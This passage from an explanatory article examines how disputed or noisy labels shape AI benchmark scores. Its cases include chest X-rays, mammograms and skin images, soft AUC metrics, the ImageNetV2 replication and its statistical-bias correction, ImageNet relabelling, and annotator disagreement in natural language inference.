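For lung opacity, an unusually white area in the lungs, the model trailed the radiologists by 5 points in accuracy on all images and by 7 on the unanimous ones, so including disputed images narrowed the gap only slightly. An apparent tie on a mixed test set may therefore be real or an artefact of the disputed images, and the only way to find out is to score the unanimous images separately.

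Elangovan and colleagues suspect that disputed labels explain earlier reports that AI had reached expert level on CheXpert, where it scored an F1 of 0.60 across five findings and radiologists scored 0.62. The radiologists' low scores do suggest a great deal of disagreement or very few positive cases, but the researchers did not test those older systems on images with unanimous labels, so their suspicion remains unproven.

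Disputed images can also reverse the ranking of two models. For lung opacity, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher F1 than Gemini 3 on images where the experts split three to two (0.69 against 0.57), but a lower F1 on unanimous ones (0.79 against 0.89). Elangovan and colleagues conclude that scores on disputed images can make the weaker model look better. Part of the reversal again comes from F1, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "yes" for nearly every image. Gemini 3 was slightly more accurate even on the disputed images (59% against 56%), and the same holds for most of the other findings.

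### Two hundred thousand mammograms

Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed published results from about 200,000 examinations in the German breast-screening programme. Two doctors had independently called each mammogram normal or suspicious, and when they disagreed, a third, consensus decision supplied the label. No other doctor's opinion was available for comparison, so the researchers simulated one by picking at random from each mammogram's existing labels. The table gives the results, with the program's accuracy calculated from the published gaps.

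| Mammograms | Simulated doctor | AI program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two doctors agreed | 100% | 58% | 42 points |
| The two doctors disagreed | 67% | 42% | 25 points |
| All | 97% | 56% | 41 points |

The gap again narrows on disputed cases, but the simulated doctor's score was fixed in advance. It picks one of the labels at random, so it always matches when both labels agree and matches two times in three when two out of three agree. The more informative result is that the program's accuracy was 16 points lower on the disputed mammograms.

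Judging from the totals, doctors disagreed on only about 9% of the mammograms, so leaving these out would raise the program's measured accuracy by 1 or 2 percentage points. Doctors disagreed much more often on the chest X-rays, where fewer than a third of the cardiomegaly labels were unanimous.

The program's 58% accuracy is measured against labels of what doctors found suspicious, and doctors can be wrong about who has cancer. Most of the program's errors by this standard were probably false alarms, since only a small minority of women in a screening programme have suspicious mammograms. The figure therefore does not mean that the program misses four cancers in ten.

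### Skin conditions

Dermatology has the same pattern in separate data. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google program on photographs that doctors at Stanford had sent to dermatologists for advice. The program named three likely conditions and was right if they included the leading diagnosis of a panel of three other dermatologists. These are the results for photographs taken in clinics:

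| Panel of three | AI program | Stanford dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% |

The program did worse than the dermatologists only on cases where the panel was unanimous. The gap was larger on photographs that patients took themselves, where the program scored 72% on unanimous cases and the dermatologists scored over 90%. A test limited to unanimous cases would therefore raise the program's score but make it compare less well with the dermatologists.

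Hard cases do not always have this levelling effect. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a test that 652 physicians took on a platform with 1,117 skin cases. *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses* (Smith, 2026) reports that the cases emphasised uncommon and difficult lesions. The best AI model scored 72.2%, against 68.2% for physicians with less than three years' experience, but expert dermatologists did better than the model. A difficult case can separate a novice from an expert if its label is reliable, but not if the label depends on which experts happened to vote.

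*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examines how the standard method of combining dermatologists' opinions affects a program's score. The test set consists of photographs taken with ordinary cameras, with 419 possible conditions. Each dermatologist could list several diagnoses in order of likelihood. The standard method gives a diagnosis a weight of 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third, adds up the weights and uses the diagnosis with the highest total as the label.

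Scoring against a single label can hide a program's failure to list a dangerous condition. In one case, six dermatologists looked at a dark red spot on the skin. Five listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Haemangioma still received the most weight and became the label, because those who listed it tended to rank it higher. Program A named three conditions, including haemangioma but not melanoma, and program B named both. Both programs count as correct when scored against haemangioma alone.

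Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with 1,000 plausible versions of the dermatologists' combined opinion, which a statistical model drew at random. The leading diagnosis was melanoma in some versions and haemangioma in others. Program B's list contained the leading diagnosis in every version, while Program A's contained it in 70% of them, or 52% with a second statistical model. Program A now rightly scores lower, because its list left out melanoma.

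The leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases in the whole test set. The programs typically scored higher against the single label than on average across many versions of the labels, so ignoring the uncertainty made the programs look better than they were. Accuracy also varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable versions.

Stutz and colleagues call the overestimate severe, but that is hard to judge from these figures. The 4 points measure the spread between versions, not the overestimate, which depends on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. With complete trust, the versions all agree and the overestimate disappears. Stutz and colleagues say nobody knows the right level of trust, so they report results for a range of levels. When they also required the programs to match the second and third most likely diagnoses,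 scores fell much further and the ranking of the programs changed.

For most patients, the exact diagnosis matters less than whether they need to see a specialist soon. Sorting the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk removed some of the disagreement, but many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level. Researchers often report a program's accuracy on "high-risk cases", but when experts disagree about the risk, it is unclear which cases belong in that group.

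### Soft metrics

A *soft metric* scores a system against the share of experts who saw the disease, without first turning that share into a yes or a no. Lionetti and colleagues give soft versions of AUC and of *average precision*, which is the mean of the precision values at each positive image when the system's images are ranked from most to least suspicious.

In the soft version of AUC, an image that three out of five experts call diseased counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative. Write *p* for the share of experts who see disease. For each pair of images, multiply the *p* of the one ranked higher by 1 − *p* of the one ranked lower. Then:

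soft AUC = sum of these products / (sum of all *p* × sum of all 1 − *p*)

Suppose four X-rays, A to D, get 5, 3, 2 and 0 votes out of five for disease, so that *p* is 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The *p* values add up to 2, and so do the values of 1 − *p*. If a system ranks the images in the order A, B, C, D, the products are:

- A above B: 1 × 0.4 = 0.40
- A above C: 1 × 0.6 = 0.60
- A above D: 1 × 1 = 1.00
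- B above C: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- B above D: 0.6 × 1 = 0.60
- C above D: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

They add up to 3.36, and the soft AUC is 3.36 / (2 × 2) = 0.84. Soft average precision similarly uses fractions of a positive instead of whole ones. The next table compares this ranking with two others.

| Ranking | AUC | Soft AUC | Average precision | Soft average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
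| A, C, B, D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| B, A, C, D | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The ordinary measures give the first and third rankings the same score, because A and B both have the label "disease". The soft measures put the third ranking last, because it places a doubtful case above a clear one. The second ranking's only mistake is to swap B and C, on which the experts were split almost evenly. This lowers ordinary AUC by 25 points but soft AUC by only 5.

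The first ranking follows the experts' votes perfectly but scores only 0.84. The highest possible soft score is below 1 whenever experts disagree, so a soft score that is lower than the ordinary score does not by itself show that the ordinary score was too high.

### What changed with soft scores

Lionetti and colleagues applied the soft measures to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of four standard image-recognition networks. On the cardiomegaly images in CheXpert, EfficientNet had the highest ordinary AUC, 0.752, and VGG-16 came third with 0.717. With soft labels, VGG-16 ranked first with 0.694, and EfficientNet fell to 0.683.

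Soft AUC was usually lower than ordinary AUC, but average precision rose in some cases and fell in others. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, VGG-16's average precision rose from 0.504 to 0.596. For irregular borders of skin lesions, the average precision of all four networks fell from between 0.76 and 0.79 to between 0.25 and 0.27. Much of this drop is probably due to how positives were counted. The ordinary labels counted every lesion above a fixed rating as a full positive, while the soft labels counted mild ones as small fractions. This lowered the share of positives, which is roughly the average precision of a random ranking.

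The researchers also rescored ten systems from a public CheXpert competition. For cardiomegaly, the system with the best ordinary AUC fell to sixth place and the fourth-best rose to first. Their scores differed by only 0.004 both times (0.947 against 0.943 before rescoring, 0.832 against 0.836 after), and a difference this small on 500 images is a poor reason to choose one system over another. The leading system stayed the same for fluid in the lungs and for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces.

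Soft scores had a clearer advantage in stability. Lionetti and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of expert votes at random from the real ones and checked how much the networks' ranking changed. Rankings by soft average precision were significantly more stable in eight of nine tasks, and rankings by soft AUC in three. This makes sense because one changed vote can flip a majority label but moves a soft label only a little.

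### Whether a disputed case can count as an error

Many people who leave disputed images out of a test argue that no answer to them can be wrong. If six trained dermatologists cannot agree on a photograph, a program that gives the minority's answer loses marks only for failing to predict a vote. Some evidence suggests that such disputes are genuine. Stutz and colleagues worked with two dermatologists to review cases with especially uncertain labels. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little of it to careless labelling.

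The argument is sound for the photograph, but the patient does have some condition, and a biopsy or a few months of follow-up will often reveal which one. The program's answer can then be judged right or wrong. Further tests do not always settle the diagnosis, though. Lionetti and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which pathologists looked at tissue from 60 melanoma cases. Their agreement had a kappa of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

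Others reply that a clinic must decide how to handle every patient, including those on whom experts disagree. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) uses the example of myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly from the share of plasma cells in the bone marrow. These cells range gradually from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists classify the borderline ones differently. The paper argues that a system is right about ambiguous cases only if it is suitably uncertain about them and humans oversee what happens next. On this view, the test should include disputed cases and check whether the system reports uncertainty or refers the patient.

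The two views conflict less than they seem to. Even if a photograph is too disputed to prove that "haemangioma" is the wrong diagnosis, we can still say a program was wrong to rule out melanoma when five out of six dermatologists had considered it. Leaving the case out of the test would hide that mistake, which is the kind most likely to harm a patient, so it is better to keep disputed cases and change what counts as a good answer.

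A test that scores how well a program flags doubtful cases must also count how often it refers patients on whom experts agree, because a program that refers everyone never misses a disputed case. Of the 500 chest X-rays, 338 had no unanimous cardiomegaly label, and few hospitals could manage to refer such a large share. Referring only those that split three to two would still mean referring 142. Another radiologist looking at the same X-ray would add only one more vote, so a referral is most useful if it leads to new information, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart.

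A program can express doubt by giving a set of possible diagnoses that is larger when the case is less clear. *Conformal prediction* chooses the size of the set so that it contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. But this guarantee depends on the quality of the labels. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) found that if developers calibrate the sets on a single label per case, chosen by vote, the sets can leave out melanoma even when experts had listed it. Labels of this kind hide expert disagreement in the test, and they can also make the program overconfident.

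Elangovan and colleagues could not examine this kind of doubt in the chest X-rays because they scored every answer as a yes or a no. A model that could identify which images radiologists would disagree on would not have scored any higher for it.

### Stratified reporting or soft metrics

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each band of expert agreement whenever experts themselves do not score highly. For yes-or-no questions, they consider any overall score below 80% an unreliable basis for judging a model. They also want researchers to publish the number of experts who judged each image.

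Separate bands are easy to understand, and they revealed the weakness on support devices, which was less visible in the overall F1. Their main drawback is that they can be very small. For some findings in CheXpert, a dozen or fewer images had a three-to-two vote, and the radiologists scored 80% or more on them. An expert with a 60% chance of being right on each image would score that high on 12 images about a fifth of the time. The bands can also differ in their share of positives, as the six enlarged hearts showed.

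Images on which all the experts agree are the best ones for comparing a model with doctors, but a model's score on them does not reliably predict how it will perform in use, because it leaves out the images experts dispute. A hospital that saw only Gemini 3's 91% on unanimous cardiomegaly labels would not expect its 63% on images where the experts split three to two.

A soft metric uses every image and gives a single figure, which is convenient for ranking systems. But it cannot show whether a low figure comes from disagreement among experts or from mistakes on clear images. The highest achievable score also varies between test sets, so a soft AUC of 0.80 may be close to the maximum on one set and poor on another.

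Elangovan and colleagues argue that soft metrics do not avoid the problem, because even an expert does little better than chance when labels are highly uncertain. This is true of a test set made up entirely of disputed images. If experts split three to two on every image in a large set, with the majority positive for half the images and negative for the other half, a perfect ranking would have a soft AUC of 0.60 and the reverse ranking would have 0.40. But in a set that also contains clear images, soft metrics give the disputed ones less influence, which reduces the problem without discarding any images.

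With few experts per image, neither method works well. With three experts, the share who choose a given label can take only four values, and one unusual opinion changes it by a third. Many test builders do not publish the individual opinions, although Lionetti and colleagues urge them to and see little risk to privacy in most cases.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 public cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, and kept the 318 whose images all three considered readable. To compare AI models with one dermatologist at a time, the researchers needed to know who had made each diagnosis, but the public data combined all the diagnoses for each case in one list. Each dermatologist's confidence falls from the first diagnosis to the last, so they tried to separate the diagnoses by treating a rise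 in confidence as the start of the next dermatologist's list. Only 78 cases were left in the end, and these were more ambiguous than the 240 that dropped out, so in this case exclusion made the test harder.

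## ImageNet: one pool of photographs, three filters

A medical AI system may score lower on routine images than on selected ones because the selected set leaves out hard cases, or because the scanner, hospital or source of labels differs. In computer vision, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) came closer to a controlled experiment. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they filtered one pool of everyday photographs in three ways and ran the same models on all three resulting test sets.

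### How a photograph got into ImageNet

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million photographs sorted into almost 22,000 categories. Researchers have long measured progress in image recognition on a 1,000-category subset, with categories such as "goldfish" and "throne". Models learn from 1.2 million of these images, and researchers usually test them on 50,000 others. The standard score is *top-1 accuracy*, the share of images for which the model's first choice matches the label.

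ImageNet's builders filled each category by typing its name into image search engines and paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to check the results. Workers saw a grid of photographs and ticked those that showed the named object. The builders had several workers judge each photograph and kept it if enough of them ticked it.

Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who ticked a photograph its *selection frequency*. Workers vote on a single proposed label, so unlike an agreement rate, it can be anything from 0 to 1. A low value may mean that the photograph shows something else, that the object is small or half hidden, or that the category has a confusing name. For example, many workers took "nail", the metal fastener, to mean fingernails. A filter based on selection frequency therefore removes both wrongly labelled photographs and difficult ones.

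### The three test sets

Recht and colleagues collected 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all of the original test images. At least ten workers judged each one. The researchers also mixed some original ImageNet test images into the grids the workers saw, and the workers ticked those 71% of the time on average.

They then built three test sets, each with 10,000 photographs, ten per category. For the first, they tried to match the selection frequencies of the original images. For the second, they drew photographs that at least 70% of workers had ticked, and for the third, they took the ten most often ticked in each category.

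| Filter | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most often ticked | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

ResNet-152, a widely used model, scored 78.3% on the original test set, 67.0% on the matched one and 80.3% on the most often ticked photographs. Using the most often ticked photographs instead of the matched set lowered its error rate from 33% to 20%.

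Wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of this, because the researchers looked at every photograph in the three sets and replaced those that didn't show the named object. But they also filtered the sets further by removing photographs that were blurry or heavily obscured, or in which the object was very small. The whole review raised one model's accuracy on the matched set by about 4 points. The published figure doesn't separate the fair correction for wrong labels from the gain due to removing hard images.

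### Why a 14-point spread matters

Measured accuracy differs by about 14 points between the strictest filter and the matched one. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the boom in neural networks, and some small models designed to match it.

The experiment measures how much a score depends on the filter. It can't establish which filter best represents the photographs people would give to a model, so none of the three scores can be called the "true" one. The formula for an overestimate needs a full set of the cases that occur in use, and the unfiltered pool of search results can't serve as that set because many of its pictures have nothing to do with the search term.

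Within a single test set, models' accuracy also depends on the share of workers who ticked a photograph. In the matched set, average accuracy on photographs that 40 to 60% of workers had ticked was about 20 points lower than on the whole set. In the original test set, accuracy on photographs in the same range was 10 to 15 points below the average. ImageNet's builders had removed many doubtful photographs, but those that remained were still harder for the models.

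### Why the rankings survived

The order of the models hardly changed. Of the 67 that Recht and colleagues tested, none moved more than five places between the original test set and the matched one. A simple formula predicted a model's new score well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 80% accuracy on the original set would get about 69% on the new one, and a model with 70% would get about 58%. Someone using the original scores would have correctly chosen the better model but could have badly underestimated how many mistakes it would make.

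Recht and colleagues offer a simple theory of how this could happen. Suppose that each image has a difficulty *d*, which is the same for every model, and that each model has a skill *s*. The chance that the model is right is Φ(*s* − *d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

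accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If σ is 1 and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, a model with a skill of 1.2 falls from 80% to 69%, and one with a skill of 1.6 falls from 87% to 78%. The better model stays ahead and loses slightly less, as in the real data.

The researchers present this as an illustration, not an established explanation. It depends on the same images being hard for all models, which is plausible for networks with similar designs trained on the same photographs. This is less plausible for very different systems, and rankings changed with the level of expert agreement in some of the chest X-ray comparisons.

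### The objection from noisy votes

The 11.8-point drop on the matched set seemed strange. Every model did worse, even though the photographs came from the same website as the original ones and workers had ticked them slightly more often. Chance could explain only about 1 point of the drop. If the cause was that developers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models could not generalize to images slightly harder than the original ones.

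Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a fault in the matching. A photograph has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. Researchers can only estimate this from about ten workers, and by chance the estimate will be too high for some photographs and too low for others.

These errors don't cancel out, because the two groups of photographs differ. ImageNet's images had already passed a filter, so most of them have a high true frequency, while the unfiltered Flickr pool contained many more photographs with a low one. If seven out of ten workers ticked one photograph from each group, the Flickr photograph is more likely to have reached that score by luck, because its pool had many more poor photographs that could have done so. Its true frequency is therefore probably lower than that of the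 ImageNet photograph.

Engstrom and colleagues explain this with two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, while those in the second are fair. To find coins in the second pile that match the first, someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. Out of 10,000 fair coins, about ten will pass. Their recorded flips are identical to those of coins from the first pile, but if someone flips them again, about half the flips will come up tails.

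Using more workers reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues calculate that the supposedly matched set is a mixture. With *n* workers per photograph, its selection frequencies follow

*n* / (*n* + *c*) × intended distribution + *c* / (*n* + *c*) × unfiltered pool

where *c* depends on the shape of the pool. In one of their examples *c* is 4. Ten workers then give a set that is 71% what the researchers intended and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the second share falls to 9%.

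The same problem affects any test builder who filters on a few votes. Suppose three annotators label each item and the builder keeps only the unanimous ones. An item that splits annotators 60 to 40 overall will still get three identical votes 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Many disputed items will therefore pass the filter with a recorded agreement rate of 100%.

### Flipping the coins again

Engstrom and colleagues tested their explanation by collecting new votes from 40 workers per photograph. They mixed original and new photographs in the same grids, so workers could not tell which set a photograph came from.

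| | Original ImageNet images | Matched new images |
|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency in the 2019 study | 71% | 73% |
| Selection frequency with new votes | 85% | 81% |

Both figures rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers and put fewer irrelevant pictures in each grid. But the new images went from 2 points ahead to about 5 behind, as expected from the coin example. The 2019 votes are further evidence, because the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14 when the researchers repeated the original matching with five votes per photograph instead of ten.

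They then estimated how the models would have scored if the new photographs' true selection frequencies had matched those of the old ones, by giving more weight to new photographs with high frequencies and less to those with low ones. The 40 votes still left some error, so they tried two ways of correcting for it. The *jackknife* leaves out one worker at a time to estimate how the error depends on the number of votes. The other method fits smooth curves to the true frequencies and to the models' accuracy at each frequency.

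| Correction | Drop in accuracy still unexplained |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting with the 40 new votes | 5.7 points |
| Reweighting and jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Fitted curves | 3.6 points |

The last figure has a margin of about 1.5 points either way and depends on the curves fitting reasonably well, but all three corrections remove at least half of the drop. Part of the remainder may come from workers who tick more or fewer boxes regardless of the picture. The original images had also passed two rounds of voting several years apart, and the new ones only one. Engstrom and colleagues could not measure these effects.

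The correction greatly weakens the claim that the models failed on new photographs of the same kind. Most of the drop in accuracy occurred because the new photographs were harder, and the drop on equally hard ones was probably a few points. The correction also weakens the evidence that the models had not been tuned to the old test. After it, a one-point gain on the old photographs went with a gain of about 1.01 points on the new ones, so newer models no longer clearly lost less accuracy than older ones.

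The correction does not remove the effect of selection frequency on accuracy. Reweighting the photographs could not have closed most of the gap unless models did much better on those that people ticked more often. The 14-point spread between the three test sets is also unaffected, since it is a direct comparison of scores. Only the sets' selection frequencies are doubtful. The 0.93 for the most often ticked photographs is probably too high, because choosing the photographs with the highest measured frequencies favors those that measured high by chance.

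### Acceptable answers that counted as errors

ImageNet's labels have another fault, which can make a model look worse than it is. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but it has only one label, usually the search term that found it. If the label is "monitor", a model that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong. Some categories are also practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

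For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the test images and allowed several per photograph. They used models to suggest labels, and where the models didn't all agree with the original label, five people judged each suggestion. An answer counted as right if it matched any of the final labels. A combination of the three best models scored 89.0% with the old labels and 91.2% with the new ones.

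Some of this increase may come from dropping photographs rather than from fairer marking. Beyer and colleagues dropped 3,163 of the 50,000 photographs because they were left with no label. If the combined model had matched the old label on 60% of these, dropping them would have raised its score to 91.0% without any new labels.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by comparing old and new labels on the same photographs. They trained seven people to relabel the whole test set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs had several valid labels. Only 1,886 photographs showed nothing from the 1,000 categories, so by this standard at least 1,277 of those that Beyer and colleagues dropped had a valid label.

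On the 48,114 photographs with a valid label, the new labels raised the measured accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 72.5% to 77.6%. But the accuracy of EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own images and labels, hardly changed (91.3% before and 91.4% after). The old labels understated accuracy much more for general-purpose models than for specialised ones.

Specialised models can learn the labellers' habits. Beyer and colleagues give the example of "desktop computer", a category in which most photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the valid labels at random would match the original ImageNet label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. They had apparently learned to predict which of several correct labels ImageNet uses, a skill that isn't useful outside the test.

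GPT-5.4's gain may be somewhat overstated, because the people who relabelled the photographs could see suggestions from AI models, including general-purpose ones. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may have influenced the relabellers.

Even the relabelling left the rankings almost unchanged. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on an earlier version of the new labels that covered 625 categories. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 14 points to 8, but no model moved more than two places. The order changed much more on photographs of a single object whose old label was wrong. EVA-02, the best model overall, came twelfth on these with 27%, and InternVL3.5, which was eleventh overall, came first with 39%. These photographs were only 6% of the total, too few to affect the overall ranking much.

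### Deleting wrong labels or correcting them

Test builders who discover wrong labels often delete the items, because that takes much less work than finding the right labels. Volkov and colleagues' results can be used to calculate the effect deletion would have had. Of the 48,114 photographs for which a valid label exists, 4,150 (8.6%) had the wrong one. The last two columns of the table use the corrected labels.

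| Model | All photographs, old labels | All photographs | Mislabelled photographs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.8% |

Deleting the mislabelled photographs would have raised EVA-02's score by more than 5 points, while correcting their labels raised it by less than a tenth of a point. These photographs were much harder than the rest. Even when scored against the correct labels, EVA-02 identified only 34% of them and GPT-5.4 only 44%. The photographs themselves were real, and people could easily take others like them.

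Some of the new labels may also be wrong, which would make the models look worse on these photographs than they are. None of the seven annotators was a wildlife expert, and many ImageNet categories are species or breeds that look alike. The project identified the species of one snake only by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. But EVA-02's accuracy was 63 points higher on the correctly labelled photographs than on the others, and errors in the new labels would have to be very common to account for that whole difference. Builders of language-model benchmarks also have to choose between repairing faulty questions and deleting them.

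### A second explanation for the 2019 drop

Relabelling may also explain some of the accuracy lost on the matched test set, now called ImageNetV2. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that the more valid labels an ImageNetV2 photograph has, the less often models predict its one official label. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found that about 48% of ImageNetV2 photographs had several valid labels, compared with 16% in the original set. The 315 models they tested lost between 6 and 14 points on ImageNetV2 when only the official label counted. When any valid label counted, they lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than 1.

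Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the drop is largely an effect of single-label scoring. But their labels for the two test sets came from different projects, and the people who relabelled ImageNetV2 may have accepted more labels per photograph. That would make it easier to give a right answer and narrow the gap even if the models were no better. Volkov and colleagues found several valid labels on 33% of the original images, twice the figure that Anzaku and colleagues used. An earlier study of 1,000 photographs from each set put the share at 30% in the original and 34% in ImageNetV2. If those figures are closer to the truth, multiple labels explain much less of the drop.

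*Re-Assessing Accuracy Degradation*, by Anzaku, Wang and colleagues, compared only photographs on which a model was about equally sure of its answers, and found a smaller drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. One would expect this if ImageNetV2 contains more photographs that leave models unsure, so the result fits the view that the new images are harder. Even if harder images explain the extra errors, a user would still see those errors.

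### Current models and photographs that people find hard

Some newer models handle poor images much better than those in the 2019 study. *LAION-C* (2025) compared people and models on pictures with severe artificial distortions. The best models matched people or did slightly better, and they usually outperformed people when the researchers covered parts of the picture or changed its brightness. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on such tests.

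Harder images still lower the scores of recent models. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) tested models on artificially generated images at three levels of difficulty, varying features such as texture, style and viewpoint. Every model did worse on the hard images than on the easy ones. In Volkov and colleagues' 2026 results, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 identified 77 to 82% of the photographs that ImageNet's workers had labelled correctly, but 40 to 46% of those they had labelled wrongly. The workers' errors are an imperfect measure of what people find hard, because careless workers also mislabel easy pictures.

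None of these studies tested current models on photographs sorted by selection frequency, so the 14-point spread may be larger or smaller today. Its size depends on how many of the same images are hard for both people and models, and that overlap can be small. When Recht and colleagues made a new version of CIFAR-10, a smaller test with ten categories, models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, but people did about as well on the images that were hardest for models as on the original images.

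*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) measured the overlap between what people and models find difficult, using videos of moving objects instead of photographs. The correlation was 0.38, so human difficulty accounted for only about 14% of the variation in model difficulty. On videos that most people got wrong, people scored 31% and the model V-JEPA2 scored 50%. Guessing would also score about 50%, and selecting videos that most people got wrong guaranteed a low human score, so the gap does not mean that the model understood those videos better.

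## Texts on which annotators disagree: inference and toxicity

Annotators disagree about what short, plain sentences mean, even though text has no blur or scanner noise. In the task of *natural language inference*, an annotator or a system reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

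In one pair, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Of the 100 people who judged this pair, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Readers who think of a parachute as safety equipment will probably say that the hypothesis follows, while those who picture someone paragliding for fun will not. People also disagree when it is unclear whether two sentences describe the same event. A report that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts a report that a boat sank in the Atlantic if both are about the same boat, but otherwise both can be true.

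### Pairs without a majority label

The boat example comes from Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, which introduced the SNLI dataset. Online workers read photo captions and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels, producing about 570,000 pairs. For a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more people chose a label. A pair received a final label if at least three of the five votes agreed. About 2% had no such majority, and the researchers left them out of both training and evaluation.

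Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same procedure on ten kinds of spoken and written English in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. In their collection, MultiNLI, 1.8% of the validated pairs had no majority label. The researchers published these pairs with a dash in place of the label and told users to leave them out of standard evaluations. *Lost in Inference* (2024), an evaluation of large language models, still followed that rule.

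Excluding pairs without a majority label barely affects scores. With three labels and five votes, such a pair must have split two, two and one, so even the best answer matches only 40% of the votes. If a model is right on 90% of the kept pairs and gets 40% credit on the excluded 2%, the exclusion inflates its score by 0.02 × (90 − 40), or one point.

Some later test sets have stricter filters. For *MSciNLI* (2024), three experts labelled 6,992 pairs of sentences from scientific papers, and the builders kept the 6,153 on which the experts' majority label matched one assigned by a program. Only about 3% of pairs had no majority label, so the program had probably been wrong on most of the rejected pairs. The builders could have kept those pairs and used the experts' label instead. With 12% of pairs missing, a model that scores 80% on the rest could score anything from 70% to 82% on the full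 set.

The SNLI and MultiNLI test sets still include most of the pairs on which people disagreed. All five labels matched for only 58% of pairs. About another 40% have a majority label, though one or two people chose a different one.

### Asking more people

If the dissenting votes were only mistakes, collecting more votes would make one answer clear. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 500 pairs from five collections. They asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

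They reasoned that if a pair has one right answer and people merely miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve. For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several. A second curve that reflected only chance would not help predict the ten ratings they had set aside.

For most pairs, one curve was enough. For about 20% of them, the more flexible model found a second group of opinions with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the two models differed, the flexible one nearly always predicted the held-out ratings better. A majority vote therefore gives a shared answer for most pairs, but for about one in five it reflects only the larger group's view.

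Raters disagreed more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context. They showed raters the same inference as two single words, as two sentences, and with a full paragraph in front, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. The researchers call the result exploratory, and some of the increase could arise because longer texts are more tiring to judge. But the evidence for separate groups of opinion also grew from words to sentences, and tiredness should scatter the ratings without sorting them into groups.

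### Accuracy by level of agreement

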